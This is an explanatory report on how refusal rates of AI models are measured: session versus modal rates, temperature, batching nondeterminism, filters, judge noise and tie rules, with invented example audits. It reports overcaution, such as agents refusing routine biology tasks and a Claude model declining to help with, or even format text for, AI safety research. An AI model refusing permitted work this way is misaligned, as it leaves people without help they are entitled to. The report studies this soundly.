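# Repeated sessions, most common outcomes and sample sizes in measuring how often AI models refuse

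## What a refusal audit measures

In a refusal audit, an auditor sends an AI model a fixed set of requests and reports how often the model declines them. The models are mostly large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to decline certain requests, such as those for instructions for building a weapon, and many providers also run a separate filter that can block a request before the model replies. An audit measures the combined effect of training and filtering, usually as a percentage for each model and often for each subject area.

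A model's refusal rate is hard to measure because the model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer the identical request in the next. Some auditors make each request once and record the result. Others make it several times and combine the outcomes into one figure, either by averaging over all the conversations or by recording the most common outcome for each request. These two methods can give different percentages from the same data.

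### Why people run them

Auditors look for two failures, answering a harmful request and declining a legitimate one. Researchers call the second over-refusal, and it is often triggered by a word that looks harmful out of context. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, gives the example "how to kill a Python process", where "kill" means to stop a program.

A refusal rate on harmful requests means little by itself, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, therefore tested AI agents on two sets of biology tasks. The 61 routine tasks came from published research. The 46 "red-team" tasks were fictional and hid a hazard, typically in an attached data file, so that an agent had to analyse the data to notice it. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates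 ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. The two rates were also strongly correlated (0.91), which the researchers attributed to the surface wording of the tasks. The red-team results alone could therefore have made the agents that refused most often look good at recognising biological danger.

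The researchers add that their routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so an ideal agent would not necessarily complete all of them. They treat refusal on that set as a measure of strictness, which each developer may set differently. Even a paired audit therefore doesn't determine how much a model should refuse, but it can show where a model falls on both scales at once. Some audits also add a fixed point at the strict end. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes 15 extra prompts that any well-aligned model ought to refuse.

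Biology gets much of the attention, but models also over-refuse in other areas, such as the requests for political criticism used in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They found no sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to help with the research at all. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, even declined to format the text of the study's own scenario descriptions, saying it did not want to assist research involving deception.

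### Prompts, sessions and labels

Papers in this area use a shifting vocabulary, so it helps to fix a few terms.

A *prompt* is one request in the audit's test set, fixed word for word. Two versions of a request that differ only in framing count as different prompts, because even small changes in framing can completely change the result. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to deflect a claim with a named rhetorical fallacy, such as attacking the speaker. GPT-5.5 refused every time when the request began by saying that the user was running a political campaign, but never when it asked the model to act as a debate coach for students, although the 80 claims and the three fallacies were the same.

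A *session* is one run of a prompt, with no memory of earlier runs. Papers also call it a trial, a run, a repetition or an epoch. Kanke combined the 80 claims with 15 request templates to get 1,200 prompts, then ran each prompt five times on each model, for a total of 24,000 sessions.

An *outcome label* is the class assigned to a session's response. The *judge*, which assigns the label, can be a person, a mechanical rule or, very often, another language model. The simplest scheme has two labels, refusal and everything else. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) uses three: refuse, partial and comply. Kanke's scheme separately counts "soft refusals", in which the model does the task but adds disclaimers that undercut it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused outright in 47.3% of Kanke's sessions and gave a soft refusal in another 24.6%, so its reported refusal rate would be either 47.3% or about 72%,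 depending on whether soft refusals count as refusals.

Auditors also have to choose whether to count blocks by the provider's filter along with refusals by the model. Wintermute and colleagues separated the two and found that, for GPT-5.5 on the routine tasks, the filter blocked 40% and the model refused 4%. Either one stops a biologist from getting the analysis done, so an audit of the service as people use it should count both. An audit of the model's own training should count only the model's refusals, but the 4% doesn't show how often the model would refuse without the filter, because the filter had already removed many of the requests the model might have declined.

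A *category* is a group of prompts that share a subject or a level of risk. Someone has to decide which prompts belong together. Larsen's 876 harmful prompts came without usable category labels, so Larsen sorted them by keyword afterwards, and 292 ended up under "other". The overall refusal rate also depends on the mix of categories, so adding fifty harmless cooking questions to the test set will lower the rate even if the model hasn't changed.

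The statistics depend on the last term, the *per-prompt refusal probability*, written *p*, which is the chance that a new session of a given prompt ends in refusal. If the model always refuses the prompt, *p* is 1, and if it never does, *p* is 0. *p* can also lie anywhere in between, partly because a model normally picks its words with some randomness. An auditor can't observe *p* directly and has to infer what it might be from results such as four refusals in five sessions. *p* also depends on the whole setup under test, including the model version, its settings, any standing instructions, the provider's filter and the judge, so changing any of these may change *p* for the same prompt.

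### Two rates from the same sessions

Suppose an audit runs each of *n* prompts in *k* sessions and labels every session as either a refusal or a non-refusal. Let *x*ᵢ be the number of refusals for prompt *i*, and *p*ᵢ the probability that a session with that prompt is a refusal.

The *session refusal rate* is the share of all sessions that end in refusal:

session refusal rate = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / (*n* × *k*)

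For any one prompt, the share *x*ᵢ/*k* will on average equal *p*ᵢ. Averaged over the prompts, the rate therefore estimates the mean of the *p*ᵢ. This holds for any number of sessions, including one. Running more sessions makes the estimate steadier and leaves its target where it was. (If some prompts have more sessions than others, the share of all sessions and the average of the per-prompt shares come apart, and the auditor has to say which one the figure is.)

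The second rate starts from the *modal outcome*, the label that occurs most often across the sessions of one prompt. With two labels and an odd number of sessions there is always a winner. The *modal refusal rate* is the share of prompts for which the winner is refusal:

modal refusal rate = (number of prompts with *x*ᵢ greater than *k*/2) / *n*

The number of sessions does affect the target here. As *k* grows, *x*ᵢ/*k* settles close to *p*ᵢ, so refusal will almost surely be a prompt's modal outcome if its *p* is above one half, and almost surely not if its *p* is below. The modal refusal rate therefore approaches the share of prompts whose *p* is above one half. If *p* is exactly one half, the prompt's modal outcome never settles. With only five sessions, a prompt with *p* = 0.4 will produce three or more refusals about 32% of the time, and the audit will then record it as one the model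 refuses. With a single session per prompt, the only label is also the most common one, so the two rates are equal.

The session refusal rate estimates the chance that a person who picks one of the audit's prompts at random and sends it once will get a refusal, while the modal refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model refuses more often than not.

### A small invented audit

The following data set is invented. An auditor runs each of 20 prompts, from four categories, in five sessions, and a judge labels every session as a refusal or not. The third column lists the number of refusals out of five for each prompt.

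| Category | Prompts | Refusals out of five, prompt by prompt | Sessions ending in refusal | Prompts with refusal as modal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 8 | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 24 of 40 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 5, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 12 of 30 | 1 |
| Politics | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 9 of 20 | 3 |
| Routine requests | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| All | 20 | | 45 of 100 | 10 |

Of the 100 sessions, 45 ended in refusal, so the session refusal rate is 45%. Ten of the 20 prompts have three or more refusals, so the modal refusal rate is 50%. Both figures describe the table correctly.

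The example is invented, and it has far more disagreement than most real data so that the effects of each method show up in a table small enough to check by hand. Twelve of its 20 prompts (60%) are *split*, meaning that their sessions did not all get the same label. Kanke, who also ran five sessions per prompt, found that GPT-5.5 refused 44.1% of the prompts in none of the five and 48.4% in all five, which leaves 7.5% split. The split share was under 2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, which hardly ever refused. Larsen found that between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts changed label, depending on the model, in five runs at temperature 1.0 (temperature controls how random the choice of each next word-piece is). Larsen tested small open models and used three labels, which give a prompt more ways to change than Kanke's refusal count does.

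### What published audits report

Larsen writes that safety benchmarks typically run each prompt once, and the over-refusal formula in *ORFuzz* (2025) likewise uses one response per query. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) bases its main comparison on one run per model but checks it with repeat runs, in which 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped and the flips very nearly cancelled out. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) also repeated its collection as a check, and refusal rates on the 138 queries common to both rounds differed by 3.04 percentage points on average. These results suggest that a single run is tolerable for estimating an overall refusal rate, but they give much less support for relying on it to judge a particular prompt.

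Other audits repeat every prompt and average the results. Kanke did so over five sessions and Wintermute and colleagues over three, and the Oversight Board calculated its rates over all responses to prompts it had repeated five times. Weidener and colleagues record the most common label for each prompt alongside the fraction of sessions refused, and Larsen uses the majority label over 20 runs as the standard for checking a single run. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, the model conducting the tests could rewind a conversation after a refusal and try another approach. They score the outcome on the last branch of the conversation, on any branch, and as an average over all the branches. If a tested model refuses at first and then complies after the rewind, it counts as refusing on the any-branch measure and as complying on the last-branch measure.

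## Why the same request is refused in one session and answered in the next

In the invented audit, one biology prompt ended in refusal in four sessions out of five. The auditor sent the same words every time, so the one different result must come from something that happened after sending. The cause could be the model's random choice of words, small differences in the servers' arithmetic, a filter or update on the provider's side, or the way the judge classified the response.

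### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Before converting them, the software divides all the scores by the temperature, *T*. If a token has probability *q* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

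*q*^(1/*T*) / (the sum of *q*^(1/*T*) over all tokens)

A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software takes the top-scoring token at every step, which researchers call *greedy decoding*.

Suppose a response can open with only one of three words. "Sorry" leads to a refusal, and "Sure" and "Here" lead to help. The table gives the chance of a refusal for three invented prompts.

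| Prompt | Probability of "Sorry", "Sure", "Here" at *T* = 1 | Refusal at *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 100% | 91% | 70% | 52% |
| B | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 100% | 46% | 40% | 37% |
| C | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0% | 7% | 20% | 28% |

At *T* = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the three probabilities for prompt A become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01 before rescaling. After rescaling, the probability of "Sorry" is 0.49/0.54, or 91%. Raising the temperature makes refusal less likely for prompt A and more likely for prompt C. With prompt B, the model always refuses under greedy decoding because "Sorry" is the most likely single token, although it would help 60% of the time at temperature 1.

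Real models have vocabularies of many thousands of tokens, but the opening matters as much as the example suggests. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that refusals follow such predictable patterns that a few tokens are usually enough to recognise one. Each new token depends on those before it, so a model that has drawn "Sorry" will tend to refuse.

Howard and colleagues tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. They recorded each model's greedy response to each prompt, then drew ten more at each of three higher temperatures. When a model had refused a prompt greedily, its responses at temperature 2.0 were still coherent refusals 91.9% of the time on average, with a range of 84% to 98% across models. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38% of those prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries. If every prompt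 had the same 8% chance of a non-refusal on each try, about 57% of them would have got at least one. The observed range is lower, which suggests that non-refusals are concentrated in a minority of prompts, though some of the 8% was garbled text, which the observed range excludes.

Howard and colleagues also limited sampling to the more probable tokens, a common way to keep text readable at high temperatures. This kind of cut-off changes *p* too, so an auditor should record it along with the temperature.

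### Flip rates at four temperatures

Larsen measured how much refusals vary across the temperatures that people more often use. The study tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B from Alibaba, and Gemma 3 12B from Google. The 876 harmful prompts came from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with duplicates and near-duplicates removed. Each model answered every prompt at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so a new seed normally gives a new series of draws. Each model therefore had 20 sessions per prompt, for a total of 70,080 responses across the four models.

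Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of sessions that received the most common label. A prompt with 13 refusals, four partial answers and three full answers scores 13/20, or 0.65. A score of 1 means all 20 sessions received the same label. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8.

Over all 20 sessions, the share of split prompts ranged from 18.4% for Gemma to 27.7% for Qwen 3, and the share of unstable prompts ranged from 6.7% to 12.0%. Larsen also reports the share of split prompts separately for each temperature, where the sessions differed only in which of the five seeds they used.

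| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

More than half of the average rise happens by a temperature of 0.3, so results at a "low" temperature are a good deal noisier than at zero. For Qwen 3, raising the temperature above 0.3 made almost no difference.

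The pooled figures of 18% to 28% are higher than those in the table partly because 20 sessions give more chances for a mixed result than five do. A prompt with a 95% chance of refusal will split in 23% of five-session tests and 64% of 20-session tests, so a split rate means little unless the auditor also gives the number of sessions. The pooled figures also mix temperatures, so they include prompts for which the model's behaviour shifted between settings.

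Some of the splitting depends on how partial answers are labeled. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts were split when partial answers had a third label of their own, 17.8% when Larsen counted them as compliance, and 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals. Instability also varied by subject. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the most unstable, with 89.3% of 112 prompts affected, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. Larsen attributes the copyright result to the models having no clear line to follow.

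Applying these rates to the large commercial models that most audits test would be a mistake. Kanke found much smaller split shares for three of those models, although with different prompts and labels. Larsen's judging was also imperfect. Two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the responses of two of the models and agreed on 89.1% of them. But most responses were refusals, so judges who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.62. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the split share for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Excluding the other responses may also have removed real variation, since judges are likely to disagree about borderline responses.

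### What still varies at temperature 0

At temperature 0, 5% to 12% of Larsen's prompts were refused in some sessions and answered in others, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw and the seed should make no difference. The judge accounts for some of this variation, and most of the rest probably comes from rounding.

A language model adds up enormous quantities of numbers for every token. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum of a 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

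The order of those sums should still be the same each time. Thinking Machines attributed the changes in order to the load on the server, in passages that Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes on his blog. A provider processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with traffic. Processors other than graphics chips have the same problem. The company rejected the common explanation that a chip's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, because computing a token usually involves no step where the finishing order could matter.

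LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about the serving software SGLang, explains how batch size can affect a model's output. Small programs called kernels carry out the model's basic operations and divide long sums into blocks. The division depends on the batch size, so the same prompt may go through slightly different arithmetic in a batch of four than in a batch of thirty. This usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token, a difference in the last digits can change which one ranks first, and the two texts then differ from that token on.

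Greedy responses to the same prompt often differ between runs. In the repeat runs of *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, only 12% to 58% of greedy responses were identical character for character, and the researchers attributed the differences to batch composition. In Larsen's study, all five greedy responses matched exactly for 73.4% of prompts with Llama but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5. Most of these differences in wording don't change the label. Qwen 2.5's text varied on more than 80% of prompts, but its labels differed on 9.2%.

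Larsen's split shares at temperature 0 are higher than the 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts that flipped in the repeat runs, but they count prompts with any disagreement among five sessions, whereas the repeat figures compare one run with another. If one session differed from the other four on each split prompt, two sessions picked at random would disagree on 40% of those prompts, or 2% to 5% of all prompts, which is roughly in line with the repeat runs.

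*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested the effect of batching directly. The first experiment ran the same prompts on three small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) under different batch conditions, using greedy decoding throughout, and compared each prompt's label across those conditions. Labels changed in 0.51% of cases for safety prompts, such as harmful requests, and in 0.14% for capability questions, which test knowledge and reasoning.

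The first result seemed to show that batching affected refusals in particular. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. The rest were errors by the automatic scorer, such as misreading a refusal that had been reworded. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, barely above the uncorrected rate for capability questions. This is a rough estimate because it relies on one person's reading, but it suggests that the first result was mostly scoring error.

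A larger test of 15 models also found no special effect on refusals, since safety and capability labels changed about equally often. The rate for safety labels ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. Models whose wording changed more between batch conditions also tended to have more label changes (a correlation of 0.91), so an auditor can get an early warning by comparing the texts of repeated runs.

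Changes between compliance and refusal may not cancel out in the overall refusal rate. They nearly did in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, but in Kadadekar's 15-model test, 159 changes went from compliance to refusal and 81 the other way. In a separate experiment that tested the effect of which requests share a batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe responses. That experiment found no effect on the overall rate, but it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points.

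Kadadekar's last experiment is the best evidence for the rounding explanation. It reran 55 cases in which the score had changed before, using a single type of server. With the standard software, 22 labels changed. With *batch-invariant* kernels, which do the sums in the same way whatever the batch size, none of the labels or text changed. An auditor who runs an open model can turn on such kernels if the software offers them, but someone testing a commercial service has to use whatever the provider runs.

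Failures at temperature 0 show that a model's outcomes vary only if repeated sessions of the same prompt disagree. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts up to 100 times each on four models and counted a response as a failure if it was unsafe, incoherent or not an explicit refusal when one was due. In a preliminary test of a small Google model, Gemma 3N E4B, about 5.5% of responses failed at temperature 0, which Broadwater takes as a sign of non-deterministic behaviour. But a model that failed the same 5.5% of prompts every time would have the same failure rate.

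Broadwater also compares three runs per prompt with 100, both at temperature 0. Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 in the three-run test, and its labels in the 100-run test give about 0.88 by the same scoring. Broadwater concludes that short tests hide failures. Three runs are more likely than 100 to miss a rare failure on a particular prompt, but the number of runs doesn't change the expected average score, and a gap of 0.10 is too large for chance. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the scoring.

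### Filters and updates on the provider's side

Commercial services add sources of variation beyond the model's own arithmetic. Some filters check the prompt before the model starts, and they normally give the same result each time because the prompt is the same in every session. Other filters check the response. Howard and colleagues describe one that scores the unfinished text after every token and can stop the model partway through. Because the model's responses vary, one may contain a sentence that triggers the filter and the next may not. If the model itself refuses a prompt in 30% of sessions and the filter stops 20% of the remaining responses, the user gets no answer in 44% of sessions (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20).

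The provider can also change the service between sessions without announcing it. It might update the model, rewrite the standing instructions that come before every conversation, or make a filter stricter. Larsen, Kadadekar, and Howard and colleagues all ran copies of open models themselves, so their figures don't include variation from such changes. Results from a commercial service may therefore vary more, and in a way that an afternoon of testing won't reveal.

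Using a model version with a date in its name should keep the auditor on the same model. Broadwater, for instance, used a version of GPT-4o mini dated July 2024 as the judge from December 2025 to January 2026. But the version name doesn't identify the filters around the model, so the auditor should also record when each session took place and can then match a sudden change in the refusal rate to a date.

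### Noise in the judge

Sometimes the judge gives identical responses different labels. Larsen isolated this at temperature 0 by looking only at prompts whose five responses were identical to the last character, so that any split in the labels had to come from the judge. Labels split on one of 643 such prompts for Llama and nine of 154 for Qwen 2.5. The judge therefore caused at least nine of the 81 splits for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0. The true number may well be higher, because the method can't detect judge noise where the texts differ even slightly.

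The judge in this test, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made its labels less consistent. Setting the judge to temperature 0, as Broadwater did, removes most of the randomness but not the mistakes, and a perfectly consistent judge can still produce a false split. If it always mislabels one particular wording of a refusal, the label will change whenever the model uses that wording. This caused most of the apparent flips in Kadadekar's first experiment, and correcting for it requires a sample of responses that people have checked.

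### What makes sessions independent

The simple formulas for estimating *p* from repeated prompts assume that sessions are independent, meaning that once *p* is known, the outcome of one session doesn't help predict the outcome of the next. Broadwater states this assumption and warns that sessions on a real service may be correlated, for example because they share a temporary condition on the servers. In that case, the calculated uncertainty would be too small.

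Each session needs a fresh conversation. If the auditor repeats the request in the same chat, the earlier refusal remains in the model's context and may well lead to another. The rewound conversations in the tests by Souly and colleagues have this problem in a milder form, because their branches share an opening. The auditor also has to turn off any feature that carries information between chats, such as a memory of the user.

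The model also has to write a new response in each session. Some systems save a finished answer and return it when the same request comes in again, so five copies of one saved answer count as only one session. Howard and colleagues saved the model's internal work on the prompt to reduce running time, which doesn't cause this problem because the model still drew every token of the response afresh. If the auditor sets one seed for all five sessions of a prompt, the software will also make the same draws each time, and the responses will be nearly identical at any temperature.

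How far to spread the sessions over time depends on the claim. Suppose a provider alternates between a strict and a lenient filter, each on half of all days, and a prompt is refused 90% of the time on strict days and 10% on lenient ones. The long-run refusal rate *p* is 0.5. If the auditor runs all five sessions within an hour, they will all give the same result 59% of the time, and the prompt will look stable. On five days picked at random, they would do so only 6% of the time. Sessions from one hour are enough for a claim about that hour, but a claim about how a service behaves over a month needs sessions from across the month, preferably at different times of day, since traffic affects the batches.

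### Testing at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the results steadier, and Larsen recommends low temperatures for services where safety is critical. An audit at temperature 0 is appropriate if the company runs its own product at that setting.

Many users run models at temperatures above 0. The default for Claude 3.5 Haiku in Larsen's study was 1.0, and people who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change the setting. For these users, a greedy run can give a consistent but wrong estimate of how often they will be refused. If an audit used equal numbers of prompts like A, B and C in the table above, it would find a refusal rate of 67% at temperature 0, with almost no prompts refused in some sessions and answered in others. A user at temperature 1 would be refused 43% of the time. Running more sessions at temperature 0 wouldn't correct the estimate, because they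 would all repeat the most likely path and miss the 60% chance that prompt B is answered at temperature 1.

With real prompts, the gap may be much smaller. Broadwater compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 and found that the overall failure rate barely changed for three of the four models. For the fourth, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, it fell from about 8% to about 3% as the temperature rose. Larsen likewise found the lowest rate of full compliance at temperature 1.0, although this may be because the models' answers were less coherent there. An auditor can't know in advance which way the rate will move for a new model, so a claim about ordinary use needs sessions run at the temperature ordinary users get.

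## How the most common outcome is computed

Once an auditor has run every prompt several times in independent sessions, four steps give the modal refusal rate:

1. Give each session's response an outcome label.
2. For each prompt, count how many of its sessions got each label.
3. Record the label with the largest count as the prompt's modal outcome.
4. Divide the number of prompts whose modal outcome is refusal by the total number of prompts.

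In the invented audit, the third biology prompt had four refusals and one non-refusal, so its modal outcome is refusal. In step 4 it counts the same as the first biology prompt, which the model refused all five times. If there are more than two labels, the auditor can repeat step 4 for each label and report the share of prompts with that label as their modal outcome.

The steps don't specify how to handle ties or scales with several kinds of refusal, and an auditor's choices there can change the refusal rate a lot. Even with two labels and no ties, which label is most common depends partly on chance.

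### The chance that a majority of sessions refuse

Suppose a prompt has refusal probability *p* and the auditor runs it in *k* independent sessions, where *k* is odd. The number of refusals then follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. The chance of exactly *j* refusals is

C(*k*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *j*)

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick which *j* of the *k* sessions are the refusals. The chance that refusal is the modal outcome is the sum of this expression over every *j* from (*k* + 1)/2 up to *k*.

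For five sessions and *p* = 0.3, the chance of exactly three refusals is 10 × 0.027 × 0.49, or 13.2%. Four refusals add 2.8% and five add 0.2%, so the chance of at least three is 16.3% after rounding. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| *p* | 1 session | 3 | 5 | 11 | 21 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
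| 0.3 | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% | 2.6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| 0.45 | 45% | 42.5% | 40.7% | 36.7% | 32.1% | 15.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

For values of *p* above one half, the chance of getting the refusal label is 100% minus the chance at 1 − *p*. For example, a prompt with *p* = 0.3 gets the refusal label in 16.3% of five-session audits, so a prompt with *p* = 0.7 gets it in 83.7%.

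When *p* is far from one half, a few sessions nearly always give the same label as a very long run, but it takes many more when *p* is close to one half. To reduce the chance of a different label to 5%, an auditor needs about seven sessions at *p* = 0.2, 15 at 0.3, 65 at 0.4 and 270 at 0.45. Halving the distance between *p* and one half roughly quadruples the number of sessions needed.

Modal rates are therefore hard to compare between audits that ran different numbers of sessions per prompt. If every prompt in a test set had *p* = 0.3, the expected modal refusal rate would be 22% with three sessions per prompt and 8% with eleven, even though the model behaved the same way in both audits. The expected session refusal rate would be 30% in both.

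In the invented audit, nine of the 20 modal outcomes rest on a three-to-two split, six of them refusals and three non-refusals. If one session of each of those six refused prompts had gone the other way, the modal refusal rate would have been 20% instead of 50%. If one session of each of the three non-refused prompts had gone the other way, it would have been 65%. The same changes would have moved the session refusal rate from 45% to 39% or 48%. It would take a lot of bad luck for all the close prompts to move together, but an individual close prompt changes label easily. Two five-session audits of a prompt with *p* = 0.6 will disagree about its modal outcome 43% of the time. (A three-to-two split also leaves *p* itself very uncertain, as the intervals later in the report show.)

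An auditor who wants only the most common outcome can stop as soon as one label has appeared in three of five planned sessions, because the remaining sessions can't change the result. But if the auditor stops early, the share of refusals no longer estimates *p* properly. A prompt stopped after three refusals in three sessions is recorded as 100%, when two more sessions might have lowered the share to 60%.

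### Even numbers of sessions

With an even number of sessions, refusals and non-refusals can tie. A prompt with *p* = 0.4 will split two to two in 35% of four-session audits. Its chance of getting the refusal label is 52% if ties count as refusals and 18% if they count as non-refusals.

Settling ties with a fair coin toss gives 35.2%, the same as for three sessions in the table above. With this rule, for any *p*, an even number of sessions is no better at finding the modal outcome than the odd number just below it, so four sessions are no better than three. An auditor who plans to use the mode might as well choose an odd number.

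Randomly removing one of the five results for each prompt in the invented audit simulates running four sessions per prompt. On average, 5.4 prompts would be tied. The expected modal refusal rate would be 59% if ties counted as refusals, 32% if they counted as non-refusals, and about 44% if tied prompts were left out.

Some auditors settle ties in favour of the stricter label, meaning the one closer to refusal. Compared with breaking ties at random, this makes a model look more over-restrictive on harmless prompts and safer on harmful ones. A good audit includes both kinds of prompt, so no single tie rule is cautious for all of them.

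### Plurality and majority

When the scale has three or more labels, the most common label can occur in fewer than half of the sessions. A label has a *plurality* if it occurs more often than any other, and a *majority* if it occurs in more than half of the sessions. Larsen gives the counts for three prompts whose labels varied a lot over 20 sessions. The last four columns show the results of applying different rules to those counts.

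| Request | Refuse, partial, comply | Plurality | Majority | Partial counted as refusal | Partial counted as compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted content | 2, 11, 7 | Partial | Partial | Refusal, 13 to 7 | Compliance, 18 to 2 |
| Harmful instructions | 3, 9, 8 | Partial | None | Refusal, 12 to 8 | Compliance, 17 to 3 |
| Copyrighted passage | 10, 7, 3 | Refusal | None | Refusal, 17 to 3 | Tie, 10 to 10 |

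The model refused the request for harmful instructions in only three of 20 sessions, yet that prompt can be classified as partial, refused, answered or undecided. Larsen chose these prompts to illustrate instability, so they are much less stable than average, but they are the kind of prompt an auditor would want to test in repeated sessions.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running tests on AI models, offers both rules. Its documentation calls a session an epoch and a rule for combining epochs a reducer. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, the default reducer is the mean, so an auditor has to choose "mode" to get the most common label or "majority" to require that a label have more than half of the sessions. Under "majority", a prompt with no such label goes unscored, so the last two prompts in the table would drop out of the results. The model was least consistent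 on those two prompts, so the auditor should report how many prompts went unscored.

An auditor can find the mode directly from labels but has to convert them to numbers to compute a mean. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* lists Inspect's standard conversion, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for an incorrect one. If an auditor scores refusals as 1 and keeps the 0.5 for partial answers, the harmful-instructions prompt averages 0.375, although the model refused it in 15% of sessions. To get a session refusal rate, the auditor first has to decide whether a partial answer counts as a refusal and score it as 1 or 0.

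An auditor can also request several reducers for the same run. A separate metric called "frequency" counts the labels over all sessions, even if the other metrics use the mode. One run can therefore give both the modal refusal rate and the session refusal rate.

### Merging labels before or after the count

Many audits use a fine scale for labelling and a coarse one for the headline figure. Weidener and colleagues use five labels in RefusalBench:

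- *compliance*, for a response that does the task;
- *partial compliance*, for one that does it with caveats and leaves out something substantial;
- *indirect refusal*, for one that deflects or answers a changed version of the request;
- *direct refusal*, for one that openly declines;
- *non-responsive*, for one that is off topic, cut off or empty for reasons other than safety policy.

Suppose five sessions of one prompt produce two direct refusals, one indirect refusal and two compliances. On the full scale, direct refusal and compliance tie at two each. If the auditor first merges the two kinds of refusal, refusal is the most common outcome, with three sessions to two.

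Merging labels can also reverse a clear result. If five responses include two compliances and one each of direct refusal, indirect refusal and non-responsive, compliance is the most common outcome on the full scale. But if the audit counts the other three labels as refusals, the merged result is three to two for refusal. Compliance came first on the full scale only because the refusals were divided among three labels.

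For a refusal rate, it makes more sense to merge the different kinds of refusal before finding the most common outcome. Otherwise the rate depends on how many kinds the scale distinguishes, and adding a new one could lower the rate without any change in the model. Merging down to two labels also guarantees a majority when the number of sessions is odd. The full scale is still useful for describing how a model usually refuses.

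The auditor also has to decide which labels to merge. Weidener and colleagues define refusal in three different ways. They count direct refusals and non-responsive answers in their methods section, direct and indirect refusals in their results, and, according to a supplementary note, all three kinds in the main test. The choice hardly changes the refusal rate over all models, because indirect refusals make up 1.1% of responses and non-responsive answers 1.3%, but it can change the rate for a particular model a great deal. On the most sensitive third of the prompts, GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate is 31.0%, 42.1% or 45.9%, depending on the definition, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's is 9.0%, 17.0% or 19.6%. These are session rates, so merging labels affects the average as well as the most common outcome.

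### RefusalBench and its two votes

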